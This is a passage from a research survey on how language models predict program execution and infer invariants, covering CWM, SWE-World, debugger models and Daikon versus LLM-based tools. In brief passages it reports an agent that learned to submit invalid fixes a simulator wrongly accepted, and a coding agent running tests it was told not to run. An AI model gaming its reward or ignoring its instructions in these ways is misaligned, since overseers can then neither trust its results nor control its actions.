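The rule rejects the first candidate and picks at random between the other two, so it submits the correct function half the time. All six predictions are right, so running the code on the same tests would leave the same tie. Only another test, such as `[4, 1]`, could break it. Prediction errors can make the choice less reliable. If the model assumed from the function's name that the first candidate returns -2 on the second list, all three would tie and the chance of submitting the correct one would fall to a third.

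According to the paper's results section, this kind of selection raised the solve rate by 2 to 8 points over submitting a single answer, though the gain stated in the introduction is up to 5.5 points. With CWM, it worked almost as well as selection by real execution. The gap was larger with Qwen 7B, but it shrank when a separate copy of the model, trained only to predict execution, did the checking.

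Selection helps because models often submit programs that fail the public tests, even though they are given those tests before writing. A single answer from Qwen3-32B passed the public tests on 56.3% of DMC problems, while at least one of ten answers did on 79.0%. A simulator can find those better answers even if it didn't write them. CWM, trained only for prediction, correctly predicted 86.1% of the outputs of Qwen3-32B's programs, and using its predictions to choose among the programs worked nearly as well as running the tests.

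### Solving, simulating and fixing

The second procedure improves one program in a loop:

1. The model writes a program.
2. It simulates the program on each public test. Each simulation starts from a fresh prompt that contains the code and the input but not the expected output, so the model can't just copy the right answer.
3. It sees the problem, the program, and the expected and predicted outputs side by side. It then either submits the program or writes a new one and goes back to step 2.

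During training, step 2 used real outputs, because a model that starts with poor predictions might learn to ignore them. At test time, step 2 used the model's own predictions instead. The model could make up to nine fixes but used an average of 3.33 turns.

In one of the paper's examples, a program had to decide whether someone could produce a target word by typing a given string and replacing some of the keystrokes with Backspace. The first draft didn't allow for pressing Backspace when nothing had been typed. The model predicted that the draft would print "NO" for all four cases in the test, compared this with the expected output, which had two "YES" answers, and found the omission.

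The table shows the share of problems solved with one submitted answer. All four rows are versions of CWM.

| Method | DMC | LCB-IO |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, no loop | 49.0 | 57.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on solving problems, no loop | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Loop with predicted outputs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Loop with real outputs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

The loop with predicted outputs beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 2.4 points on DMC (about seven problems) and 1.3 points on LCB-IO (about four). With real outputs the gains were 4.5 and 2.8 points, so simulation captured roughly half the benefit of running the code. The loop also uses more computation per problem than a single answer. Choosing the best of ten separate programs worked even better, probably because the model tends to keep patching its first approach in the loop.

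### Where the gain comes from

The loop could have scored higher because the model wrote better first drafts or because it made good use of its predictions. Maimon and colleagues tracked what happened to the drafts on DMC's hidden tests, which makes it possible to tell the two apart:

| First draft | Final program fails (%) | Final program passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 31.8 | 10.4 |
| Passes | 5.0 | 52.8 |

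The first drafts passed 57.8% of the time, three percentage points less than the answers of the model trained only to solve problems. Revision left 52.8% of all drafts correct, broke 5.0% and repaired 10.4%, which raised the pass rate to 63.2%. The model's whole advantage therefore came from checking and revising its drafts.

The drafts may have been weaker because a quarter of the model's training samples were prediction exercises, which left less practice at solving problems. The model may also have learned to write less careful drafts when it would check them later. The public test results fit the second explanation better. Only 66.7% of its first drafts passed those tests, compared with 74.7% of the other model's answers, a much wider gap than on the hidden tests.

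Together with the fine-tuning results, this supports the idea that traces help by letting a model simulate code while it works.

### Loops and traces without the training

The loop lowered solve rates when Maimon and colleagues used it with models that hadn't been trained for it. Qwen3-32B's solve rate fell by 10.6 points on DMC and 20.1 on LCB-IO, and the released CWM's fell by 4.8 and 7.4. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models often predicted outputs wrongly and ignored the feedback. The released CWM predicted only 57.7% of outputs correctly on DMC. The chance of solving a problem at least once in ten tries hardly changed for either model, so both could still write correct programs but were less likely to submit one.

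Using real traces instead of predicted ones doesn't necessarily help either. In a study of trace formats, Wang and colleagues gave seven models real traces at test time, so prediction errors couldn't affect the results. They tested two procedures. In one, a model wrote eight programs and then had up to four rounds to debug them using feedback from the public tests. In the other, a language model judged 16 candidate programs. They ran each procedure without traces and with traces in four formats, which gives 56 comparisons across the seven models on easy LiveCodeBench problems.

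Traces raised the score in 21 comparisons, lowered it in 21 and left it unchanged in 14. Only one format stood out, a list of just the changed values, which did at least as well as no trace in at least 11 of its 14 comparisons. But with four formats, one could easily look good by luck. The test was also small. Many scores change in steps of 3.85 points, which suggests it had only 26 problems. Some models solved all of them without traces.

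Repeated attempts with ordinary test results helped far more. Debugging without traces raised Llama 3.1 8B from 34.6% to 67.7% and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B from 61.5% to 83.9%. The gains seem to come mainly from showing the model which test failed and what the program returned, while the intermediate states seem to add little. Maimon and colleagues' loop also passes on only the predicted output. They think the full simulation could be more useful because it shows why a test failed, but it made training unstable in early trials.

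### Simulating whole repositories

Contest programs are easy to run, so simulating them saves little. There is more reason to simulate large projects, which often need an environment with particular versions of many packages. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces this environment with language models. Its agent reads and edits real files, but when it tries to run code, one model predicts what the terminal would print. A second model predicts the final test report.

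On SWE-bench Verified, an agent solved 68.4% of problems with real execution and 60.2% with simulated feedback. An untuned general model in the simulator's role gave 59.4%, so most of the simulator's skill didn't come from specialised training. The second model's pass or fail verdicts on the final tests were right 77% of the time. When a smaller version of that model chose among eight attempts by a different agent, the solve rate rose from 55.0% to 68.2%.

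These numbers probably overstate what simulation could do for a new bug. According to Sun and colleagues, both simulators receive the reference fix, although the agent does not, and the second also receives the official tests. A developer with an unsolved bug would have neither the fix nor those tests. Training is a more natural use because the training problems already have known fixes. An agent fine-tuned on 5,700 simulated sessions solved 52.2% of problems, about the same as the 51.4% for one fine-tuned on real sessions. But a simulator can also reward the wrong behaviour. When the simulator gave verdicts without reasoning during reinforcement learning, the agent learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the simulator wrongly accepted.

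The study also lacks a control agent that gets no feedback from running code, real or simulated. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, tested this condition with two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They used 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the original SWE-bench.

| Agent | Benchmark | Told not to run tests (%) | Free to run tests (%) |
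|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| | Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| | Verified | 73 | 75 |

Running tests added only 1.25 points on average, which is not statistically significant. Without test runs, Claude Code used 56 to 62% fewer tokens and took about half the time, though Codex saved almost no tokens or time. Claude Code sometimes ran tests when it wasn't supposed to, and when the researchers blocked test commands on Verified, it solved 63% of the problems, four points below its score with free access to tests. With 100 problems per comparison, the study could have missed a real difference of several points, and the models may have memorized some of the fixes.

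Even so, if an agent loses only a few points without any feedback, the SWE-World agent, which loses eight points with simulated feedback, might do better by ignoring it. The two studies used different agents and problems, so only a direct comparison could settle this.

Lin and colleagues also found a reason why execution helped so little. Of the commercial agents' failed fixes, 81 to 100% had passed the tests the agent chose to run. A perfect simulator would have predicted that they pass, just as it would for the function that returns the last element. In these cases the agent needed better tests rather than more accurate predictions.

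### When to run the code instead

Simulating a contest program requires a model to generate hundreds or thousands of tokens for each test, while running the program usually takes seconds. Simulation is therefore most promising when code can't run at all, takes hours to run, or might do damage. In the talk *Code execution for Code World Model training*, McMilin (2026) similarly recommended real execution for training and predictions for expensive or risky deployments.

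Running programs that train machine-learning models can take a lot of time and computation, and an agent may try dozens of them and discard most. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, had a language model predict which of two such programs would score higher, and ran only the promising ones. The predictions were right 61.5% of the time, but the agent reached its results six times faster and scored 6% better than agents that relied on execution.

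Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, argue that simulating the run is the wrong way to make this choice. A simulated run adds no evidence, because the model derives it from the code and task description it already has. They prove that a selector that simulates runs can't beat the best selector that chooses directly from the same information. The proof concerns the best possible selectors, so writing out the steps could still help a real model use its information better. It does help with contest programs, where the code and the input fully determine the output. The score of a machine-learning program, however, also depends on data that the selector sees only in summary.

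ForeCritic, an alternative, learned from 5,000 pairs of programs that had already been run. It reads two programs and estimates the probability that each will score higher than the other, without predicting their execution. It picked the higher-scoring program in 79.4% of new pairs from the same 26 tasks, compared with 53 to 62% for general-purpose models. On pairs where it had seen neither program in training, it was right 71.5% of the time.

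Lee and colleagues then used ForeCritic to replace most of the runs in two agents, AIDE and ML-Master. Average time per task fell from 3,164 to 725 seconds in one agent and from 3,711 to 497 in the other, with scores almost unchanged. A weaker selector, which chose correctly on only 56% of pairs, was also fast but lowered AIDE's average score from 0.600 to 0.499 and ML-Master's from 0.616 to 0.484. Each agent attempted only ten tasks, once each, so the exact differences are uncertain.

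ForeCritic's probabilities also offer a way to decide when to fall back on real execution:

| Minimum confidence | Pairs decided without running (%) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 79.4 |
| 0.7 | 72.2 | 86.8 |
| 0.9 | 38.3 | 95.2 |

An agent could accept confident predictions and run the code otherwise. Lee and colleagues recommend sending uncertain choices to a person or to real execution when an action might cause harm. Their agents also run the final program before submitting it, so a bad prediction can waste effort or lead the agent to discard a better program, but the final run would still reveal a crash.

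Software agents can use their forecasts in a similar way. When the ANTE agent of Ge and colleagues predicts that its next check will fail, or has low confidence in its forecast, it drafts three alternative actions and executes the one with the best forecast. This raised its SWE-bench Verified score by 1.4, 2.4 and 0.6 points at 7B, 14B and 32B parameters. The 7B and 32B gains are smaller than the standard errors for the agent without this step. But the 7B agent used only 31% more tokens than for a single attempt, while four full attempts used more than four times as many.

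ANTE has a fixed rule for when to consider alternatives. Agents that must decide for themselves when to simulate do less well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues offered agents a simulator as an optional tool. Many agents, especially the more capable ones, rarely used it, and when they did, they often overrode its predictions with their own confident guesses.

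## What trained models can and cannot predict about a running program

Simulated execution is useful only where the predictions are right, and their accuracy depends heavily on the program. Diagnostic studies measure this accuracy by asking a model what a given program does when it runs, without asking the model to write code. Several of these studies examine CWM because it produces traces that researchers can check line by line.

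### Line-by-line accuracy

Meta's team tested CWM on the 800 CRUXEval functions and on held-out functions from its own trace data. *CWM* reports these results for full traces:

| What had to match the real run | CRUXEval (%) | Held-out functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 88.0 | 94.4 |
| Program states | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Executed lines | 96.5 | 98.0 |

At least 99.6% of the traces followed the required format. CWM scored much lower, 58.1%, when it had to predict the return value in its trace format without writing out the steps.

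CWM scored higher with free reasoning in English (94.3%) than with a full trace, but this advantage came from reinforcement learning. Before that stage, it scored 83.3% with reasoning and 87.3% with traces, and reinforcement learning barely changed the trace score.

### Strings cause most of the errors

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined where the traces go wrong. The study gave CWM finished functions with inputs, and allowed it 8,000 tokens for each trace. CWM predicted 85.0% of 800 CRUXEval outputs and 91.4% of 723 outputs from HumanEval programs. The wrong answers on CRUXEval were mostly strings:

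| Type of output | Share of all outputs (%) | Share of wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| String | 46.4 | 72.8 |
| List | 24.6 | 8.8 |
| Integer | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Dictionary | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| True or false | 6.1 | 3.5 |

These shares imply that CWM got about 22% of string outputs and 7% of other outputs wrong. In one case it had to reverse some digits and wrote `61452` instead of `641524`. The pattern was the same on HumanEval, where strings made up 17% of outputs and 44% of wrong answers.

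Rahmani then tested chains of simple functions, each applied to the result of the one before. The string chains used 15 functions that CWM handled well on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors were independent, a chain of five would come out right 0.953⁵, or 79%, of the time. The real scores, from 100 chains of each length, were far lower:

| Functions in the chain | Correct (%) | Expected if errors were independent (%) |
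|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 91 |
| 3 | 58 | 87 |
| 4 | 39 | 82 |
| 5 | 25 | 79 |

On chains of five functions that handled numbers, lists and other non-string values, CWM got all 70 right.

Rahmani blames tokenization, in which the same characters can become different tokens depending on their neighbours. For example, `-.` is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear in the tokens for `a-.-.b`, so a model that has to split the string at `-.` can't simply look for a matching token.

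This is plausible, but the string and non-string functions also differed in difficulty. The non-string functions were very easy, such as adding 0 to the end of a list, and some returned their input unchanged. One of the string functions put a separator between all the characters, which nearly doubles the length of the string and makes the next step harder. When Rahmani rewrote failed programs to show more intermediate values, in some cases character by character, the CRUXEval score rose to 90.4%, but the string chains improved by only 3 to 5 points. Even these gains may be overstated, because Rahmani rewrote only programs that CWM had failed, so the score could not go down.

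### Losing the place in long runs

Long runs are hard for CWM partly because it writes something at every step. On HumanEval, 4.1% of traces ran out of tokens, almost as many as the 4.5% that gave a wrong answer. A larger token limit would let some of these traces finish, but not those of programs that loop forever.

To separate length from other difficulties, Rahmani used programs that only shuffle the values of five variables, from 8 to 128 times. A version with three variables would start like this:

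```
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b, c = b, c, a     # now 2, 3, 1
a, b, c = b, a, c     # now 3, 2, 1
```

CWM's accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. The usual cause was that CWM wrote a line that was not the next one in the program. In the example, it might write `a, b, c = c, a, b` as the third line and correctly work out that this gives 1, 2, 3. But the program contains no such line, and the mistake carries into the later states.

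Rahmani therefore supplied the true line at each step and had CWM predict only the values. CWM then got the final state right 90% of the time after 128 shuffles. If errors were independent, its accuracy would be about 99.9% per step.

The shuffling lines look almost identical, so the model probably loses its place easily. Lines in ordinary code differ more, and CWM predicted them about as well as it predicted states. An ordinary program could also copy out the next line, leaving the model only to predict the values and choose the branch.

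### Stepping, skipping and running backwards

Programmers rarely look at every step of a run. They use a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at chosen points and shows its variables. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained models to predict what a debugger would show after each command. Suppose the buggy `largest` has been called on `[-5, -2]` and is paused just before `m = 0`:

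| Command | Where the program stops next | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Step into | The next line to run, inside another function if the current line calls one | `for x in nums`, with `m` = 0 |
| Step over | The next line to run in the same function | The same |
| Breakpoint at `return m` | The next time the program reaches that line | `m` = 0, `x` = -2 |
| Step return | The function's return | Returns 0 |
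| Continue | The end of the program | Normal exit |

The researchers fine-tuned CWM on 50 billion tokens of such sessions and tested it on 800 cases per command. It predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the first four commands, and it predicted single steps more accurately than jumps. Most errors were in the values of variables, and the model usually predicted correctly which line came next.

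A model can skip ahead to avoid writing a full trace. With the step-return command, the debugger model correctly predicted 77.9% of CRUXEval outputs in a single jump, almost 20 points more than the original CWM. A breakpoint on the return line raised this to 83.2%, not far below the 87.7% that CWM averaged with full traces. Accuracy fell as the jump skipped more of the run, and fell faster for a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

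The model can also predict backwards, from a return value to arguments that could have produced it. On CRUXEval, 66.5% of the inputs it predicted gave the right output when the researchers ran them, but only 23.1% matched the original input, because many inputs can lead to the same output. For example, the buggy `largest` returns 0 for both `[-5, -2]` and `[0]`. Backward prediction could help a tester find inputs that trigger a particular wrong result.

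### Predicting whether a program stops

A finite trace can't show that a program runs forever. Meta's team tested whether CWM could predict whether a program terminates, using 115 Python programs that do and 115 that don't. A Llama model had translated them from C programs in two public collections, and the team checked that each translation still behaved as labelled. A prediction that a program never stops had to include an input that makes it run forever, and it counted only if the program was labelled non-terminating and was still running on that input after five seconds.

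| Model | Immediate answer (%) | Prompted to reason step by step (%) | Full reasoning mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 37 | 55 | 94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49 | 68 | 94 |

Always answering "it terminates" would score 50%. CWM did no better than Qwen3-32B, which was not trained on Meta's traces, so the test provides no evidence that trace training helps models predict termination.

The programs were also small, and half of them ran forever, a far higher share than in practice. If only one loop in 100 never ended and a model judged 94% of each kind correctly, about six in seven of its warnings would be false alarms. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models were almost as good as specialised verifiers at classifying whether programs terminate, but often failed to give a machine-checkable proof.

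### Frontier models

CRUXEval no longer separates the best models. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested models on 684 of its functions, and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.1%. The researchers then made ten new inputs for each function by altering the original one:

| Model | Original inputs (%) | Changed inputs (%) | Functions with every input right (%) |
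|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 |

If GPT-5.2's errors had been spread at random, it would have got all ten changed inputs right for only about 10% of functions, so its errors must cluster in particular functions.

Inputs that crash the program, which are the cases that matter for preconditions, were harder for all three models. GPT-5 Nano named the right error in 72% of these cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5.2 in 15%. Prompting for an output value may have led the models to produce one even when the program crashed.

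Models also differ in how well they predict longer program runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) uses 400 cases, mostly from programming contests. Each case has one program and two inputs, the first producing a short run and the second a long one. In one case, the loop runs 5 times on the first input and 1,002 times on the second. The models could not run code.

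| Model | Output, short run (%) | Output, long run (%) | Variables during the loop (%) | Variables after the loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

The first four rows show models with high reasoning effort. Their scores differ by up to 11 points on short runs and by up to 49 points on variables during the loop.

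Out of 2,397 pairs of Python questions, 528 answers changed from correct to wrong with the longer input, and 147 changed from wrong to correct. Length may not be the only reason, because a different input can also lead to other branches, larger numbers and a longer answer. The questions about variables came from the long runs and required several exact values at once.

A small additional trial gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct invariant, such as a rule relating one iteration to the next, for each of 12 hard programs. With three attempts per program, the model got 26 of 36 outputs right with the invariant and 24 without it in one answer format. In the other format, it got 24 right either way. The model sometimes stated the rule correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake.

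Real repositories are harder still. Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, wrote 480 questions about test runs in 12 Python projects. Models could read the files but not run them. GPT-5.4 did best, with 37.7% overall:

| Question about | Number of questions | GPT-5.4 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants over several tests | 42 | 81.0 |
| The path through one function | 23 | 69.6 |
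| The values of variables | 106 | 48.1 |
| The path across functions | 78 | 25.6 |
| Which assignment supplied each value | 59 | 6.8 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows partly reflects the form of the answers. An invariant question may need only a yes or no, while the last kind can require dozens of line pairs, all of which must be correct. But when the researchers read 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers, they attributed only 7% to formatting or near misses. Sometimes the model followed the right path but got the values wrong. In one case, it judged an invariant to be true even though the actual run had violated it, apparently because the property seemed likely to hold.

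All these tests depend on the model being unable to run the program, but an agent with Python can execute a CRUXEval function. *Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents puzzles designed for such agents. In each puzzle, the agent must fill in a program's missing names, constants and operators so that it follows a given path and returns a given value. The best of five frontier models solved 77% of small puzzles and 54% of large ones. Agents can still fill in all the blanks and run the program to check their answer, so the puzzles test search as well as reasoning about code.

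### Understanding, format or memory

A high score could mean that a model has learned what code does. It could also mean that the model has learned what traces look like, or that it remembers common functions and their outputs. These explanations predict different failures:

| What the model has learned | Where its accuracy should fall |
|---|---|
| How code behaves | Gradually, as runs get longer or operations harder |
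| The format of traces | When the question comes in another form |
| Familiar functions and answers | On new inputs, renamed variables or rewritten code |

GPT-5.2's results seem to come partly from memory. Its score fell by about 20 points on new inputs, and to about 76% when Spiess and colleagues renamed the variables or rewrote the code without changing its behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 95% in both cases. However, each model ran with its default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning. That could matter a lot, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score on short runs doubled with more reasoning.

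*When Names Disappear* (2025) reports more direct evidence of memorization. Some models, given a familiar function with a new input, returned the answer to the old input. For example, a model might answer 4 for `largest([3, 1, 9])` because a published test used `[3, 1, 4]`. Such answers mostly disappeared when the researchers disguised the names in the code, which suggests that the names had triggered recall of the old answers. *RepoReasoner* (2026) found that every model it tested did worse on rewritten versions of repository code.

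Changed inputs can also be harder than the originals. Taherkhani and colleagues took 58 questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly and used a language model to find new inputs that reached unusual cases. GPT-5.4 failed on 33 of the 52 usable variants. The search favoured inputs that GPT-5.4 got wrong, so the size of that drop is weak evidence of memorisation. Two models that were not used in the search also lost about half their correct answers, but that may be because the new inputs were harder.

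Testing a model on programs it has just written is a useful check, because no published answers exist for them. Maimon and colleagues trained a version of CWM to write and check code, and it predicted the outputs of its own contest programs 80 to 87% of the time. It might still recognize a standard algorithm instead of simulating the program.

CWM has clearly learned some of what code does. It can't have memorized the results of 128 arbitrary shuffles, and its good results with English reasoning show that its ability isn't tied to the trace format. But its knowledge is uneven, and its predictions can quickly go wrong on the string chains. By contrast, the model that Gupta and colleagues trained only on CodeTrace learned to predict logs but didn't improve on CRUXEval, so it looks much more like it learned a format.

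### From predicting code to writing it

These results don't show how well a model will write code. A diagnostic test supplies the program, so the model never has to choose an algorithm or work out what the user wants. Beck and colleagues suggest using their debugger for program repair but did not test this use. In CWM's 8B ablation, output prediction improved by 29 points, but performance on SWE-bench Verified did not improve. The CodeRL+ probes could not show whether a model uses its information about variable values when it writes code.

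Rahmani's error counts suggest a way to test whether poor prediction leads to bugs. If it does, the programs CWM writes should fail more often when they handle strings than when they handle lists or numbers, and this gap should be wider than for a similar model trained without traces. Researchers could check this by sorting both models' failed programs by data type.

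## How far inferred invariants and contracts can be trusted

A trace records one run on one input, but a precondition, postcondition or invariant covers many inputs. These properties could therefore teach a model more than traces about what code should do. But programmers rarely write contracts, so anyone training a model on them has to infer most of them from recorded runs, source code or task descriptions. Some inferred properties are false, and others are true but too obvious to catch a bug.

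### How Daikon infers properties from runs

Daikon is the most widely used tool for inferring likely invariants from runs, according to Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*. Ernst was also the lead author of the 2007 paper on Daikon. The tool works in five steps:

1. It instruments the program to record the values of variables each time a function starts or returns.
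2. It runs the program's tests and saves the values in a file.
3. It fills in every template from a fixed library with those variables. Typical templates are "*x* is never null", "*x* is at least *c*" and "*x* is an element of *y*".
4. It discards any property that fails in a recorded run.
5. It reports the rest, apart from those that a statistical test finds likely to be coincidences.

Suppose a tool of this kind runs four tests on the corrected `largest` and on the buggy one, in the order `[3, 1, 4]`, `[2]`, `[4, 1]`, `[-5, -2]`:

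| Candidate property | On the correct code | On the buggy code |
|---|---|---|
| The result is 4 | Fails on `[2]` | Fails on `[2]` |
| The result is the last element | Fails on `[4, 1]` | Fails on `[4, 1]` |
| The result is at least 0 | Fails on `[-5, -2]` | Survives |
| The result is in the list | Survives | Fails on `[-5, -2]` |
| The result is at least every element | Survives | Survives |
| The result is even | Survives | Survives |

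The two versions return the same results on the first three tests, so the tool would infer the same properties from both. The fourth test rules out the spurious property "the result is at least 0" for the correct code, but no test can rule it out for the buggy code.

The statistical test in the last step is meant to filter out coincidences such as "the result is even". If odd and even results were equally likely, four even results in a row would happen by chance one time in 16. At Daikon's default confidence level of 99%, a test based on this reasoning would need seven in a row before accepting the property. But it would never reject "the result is at least 0" on the buggy code, because that property doesn't hold there by coincidence.

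### Why many of its properties are false

Many invariants inferred from real test suites hold only by coincidence. In *Are My Invariants Valid?*, Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019) ran Daikon on seven C# projects and had experienced programmers judge nearly 500 of the inferred preconditions and postconditions. The programmers judged 31.7% valid, 42.6% invalid and 25.7% irrelevant to the function. They also marked about 17% of the valid ones as not useful, so roughly a quarter of all the conditions they judged were both valid and useful.

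Only 26.5% of preconditions were valid, compared with 35.7% of postconditions. Preconditions may be valid less often because they depend entirely on which inputs the tests use. In one project, a method added a number to a counter, and the tests called it only once on each new counter. Daikon inferred that the counter must be 0 before every call.

Hellendoorn and colleagues then trained a neural network to recognize false properties, which required many labelled examples. They inferred properties from random tenths of each test suite and labelled a property valid if it also held in the other samples. The labels were unreliable because nearly 30% of the properties that the programmers had judged invalid passed all the tests and were therefore labelled valid.

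These labels also made a weak model look good. The score was the chance that a model ranks a valid property above an invalid one, so guessing would give 50%. On the automatic labels, a network that saw only the property scored about 75%, and one that also saw the code scored 76%. On the programmers' labels, they scored 60.9% and 83.0%, respectively. Anyone who trains a model on properties that merely passed some tests could misjudge its progress in the same way.

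### Letting a language model propose the properties

Pei, Bieber and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to use language models for this task in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Program Invariants?* They fine-tuned a model to predict invariants from source code without running the code, and its predictions were about as good as those of a tool that had seen five runs. Arvan and colleagues report that the model reached 86% precision and recall, measured against what Daikon infers from 200 runs per program. These figures measure agreement with Daikon, not correctness. Sun, Agashe and colleagues (2025) point out in *ClassInvGen* that a model trained on Daikon's output inherits Daikon's tendency to fit the tests too closely.

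Oca, the tool that Arvan and colleagues built in 2026, uses a language model instead of templates to propose properties. For the start and end of each method in a Java project, it prompts the model for up to five properties, providing the method's code and a description of its class. Oca inserts these properties into the program as checks and runs the project's existing tests. It reports a property if the tests reached the check at least once and the property never failed.

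One method in Spring, a Java framework, converts a value to a requested type. Oca inferred that if the value already has a suitable type, the method returns it unchanged. Daikon inferred only that the method does not change one of the object's fields.

Giving the model real inputs and outputs from test runs slightly reduced the number of properties that survived the tests, from 19,273 to 18,804. The model sometimes focused too much on details of those runs, such as the range of the numbers. Giving it a description of the class worked better, and 20,518 properties survived.

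Oca's properties can contain almost any Java expression, so checking them can interfere with the program. The tool has several safeguards:

- **Bad candidates.** Oca rejects properties that are true by their form alone, mention unknown variables or create new objects, and then any that do not compile.
- **Changed data.** A check might call a method that removes an item from a list. If a test fails that passed before, Oca reruns it with different subsets of the checks until it finds the culprit, then disables it.
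- **Checks inside checks.** A check might call a method that has checks of its own, with values that the program would never have used. Oca therefore runs only one check at a time in each thread.
- **Endless checks.** If a run stalls, Oca stops it, disables the check that was running and starts again with more time.

The safeguard against changed data works only if some test notices the change.

Arvan and colleagues compared the two tools on 11 projects:

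| | Oca | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| False properties in the inspected sample | 9 of 50 (18%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Properties that call the project's own methods | 28% | None |
| All properties reported | 53,993 | 1,109,228 |
| Total time | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Disk space | 27 GB | 827 GB |

For the inspection, one author prepared 50 properties from each tool and rewrote Daikon's in Java to look like Oca's. Two other authors, who did not know which tool had produced each property, judged separately whether it followed from the code and the programmer's intent. They agreed on 89 of the 100, and a third author settled the rest.

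The 58-point gap is about seven times its standard error. The judgements are not fully independent because the sample covers only 19 methods, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The reviewers may have recognized some properties as Oca's, since Daikon's never call a project's own methods.

Daikon reported about 20 times as many properties, so it may well have found more true ones, but a user would have to pick them out from a much larger number of false ones. A few projects account for most of its long total time. Daikon was faster than Oca on four of the 11 projects, but on Netty, a networking library, it took 1,550 minutes and Oca took 60.

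### What passing the tests shows

Better tests should remove more false properties. ClassInvGen, a tool for C++ by Sun and colleagues, has a language model write both class invariants and test inputs. Class invariants are properties that must hold before and after every public operation on a data structure. For example, a sorted tree must still be sorted after someone adds a number. The tests are sequences of valid operations with no expected results, because they are meant to show which invariants are false.

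The researchers tested ClassInvGen on nine textbook data structures. GPT-4o wrote about 25 invariants for each, and 77% passed unit tests that the model had not seen. ClassInvGen then filtered the invariants with its own tests and let the model repair the failures once. It kept about 22 per structure, all of which passed the unit tests. The researchers also reviewed the passing invariants by hand and judged them correct. However, they had first fixed a few bugs in the data structures, so the 100% pass rate applies to inference from correct code.

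The same study shows how false properties can get through two sets of tests. Sun and colleagues ran Daikon on the generated tests and filtered its output with the unit tests. Of the 47 properties that survived, seven were false. One was that the numbers in a vector are always in increasing order. It survived because both sets of tests happened to add the numbers in that order.

Tests can miss errors even if they execute every branch of the code. The input `[3, 1, 4]` alone executes every branch of the buggy `largest`, since the condition in the loop is true for 3 and false for 1. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) had 24 models write contracts for 40 tasks from descriptions. Their handwritten tests covered every branch of the reference programs, but when they added automatically generated tests, 9.6% of the postconditions they had accepted from Claude 3.7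 Sonnet turned out to be wrong.

A verifier can search for counterexamples beyond the tests. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) uses one to evaluate contracts for the HumanEval+ problems. In its task, NL2Contract, the model receives a function's name, arguments and description, but not its code, and writes both preconditions and postconditions. The paper compares this with an earlier prompt for postconditions only.

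| Model | What it had to write | Passes the tests (%) | Sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | Full contract | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| | Postcondition only | 86.6 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | Full contract | 80.5 | 72.8 |
| | Postcondition only | 75.9 | 13.4 |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | Full contract | 73.6 | 66.7 |
| | Postcondition only | 59.1 | 11.5 |

A sound contract accepts only valid inputs, and the correct program satisfies it on all of them. About 7 to 8% of full contracts passed the tests but were not sound. The share is much larger for postconditions alone, mainly because nothing excludes invalid inputs. For example, "the result is in the list" is a correct postcondition for `largest`, but without a precondition, a verifier could report a bug on the empty list.

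Even the soundness figures are probably too high. Richter and Wehrheim counted a contract as sound if CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break a Python function's assertions, found no violation in 60 seconds. For many functions, CrossHair cannot prove that no violation exists.

### Loop invariants that a verifier can prove

For small loops, a verifier can often prove that a property holds in every run. For this proof, the invariant must pass the three checks described earlier, on entry, after each iteration and at exit. A property that holds in every run can still fail the second check if it is too weak to guarantee that it holds after the next iteration. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) notes that Pei and colleagues did not aim for invariants strong enough for a proof.

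In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) tested GPT-4o on 210 small problems known to have a solution. An automatic prover checked each answer, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

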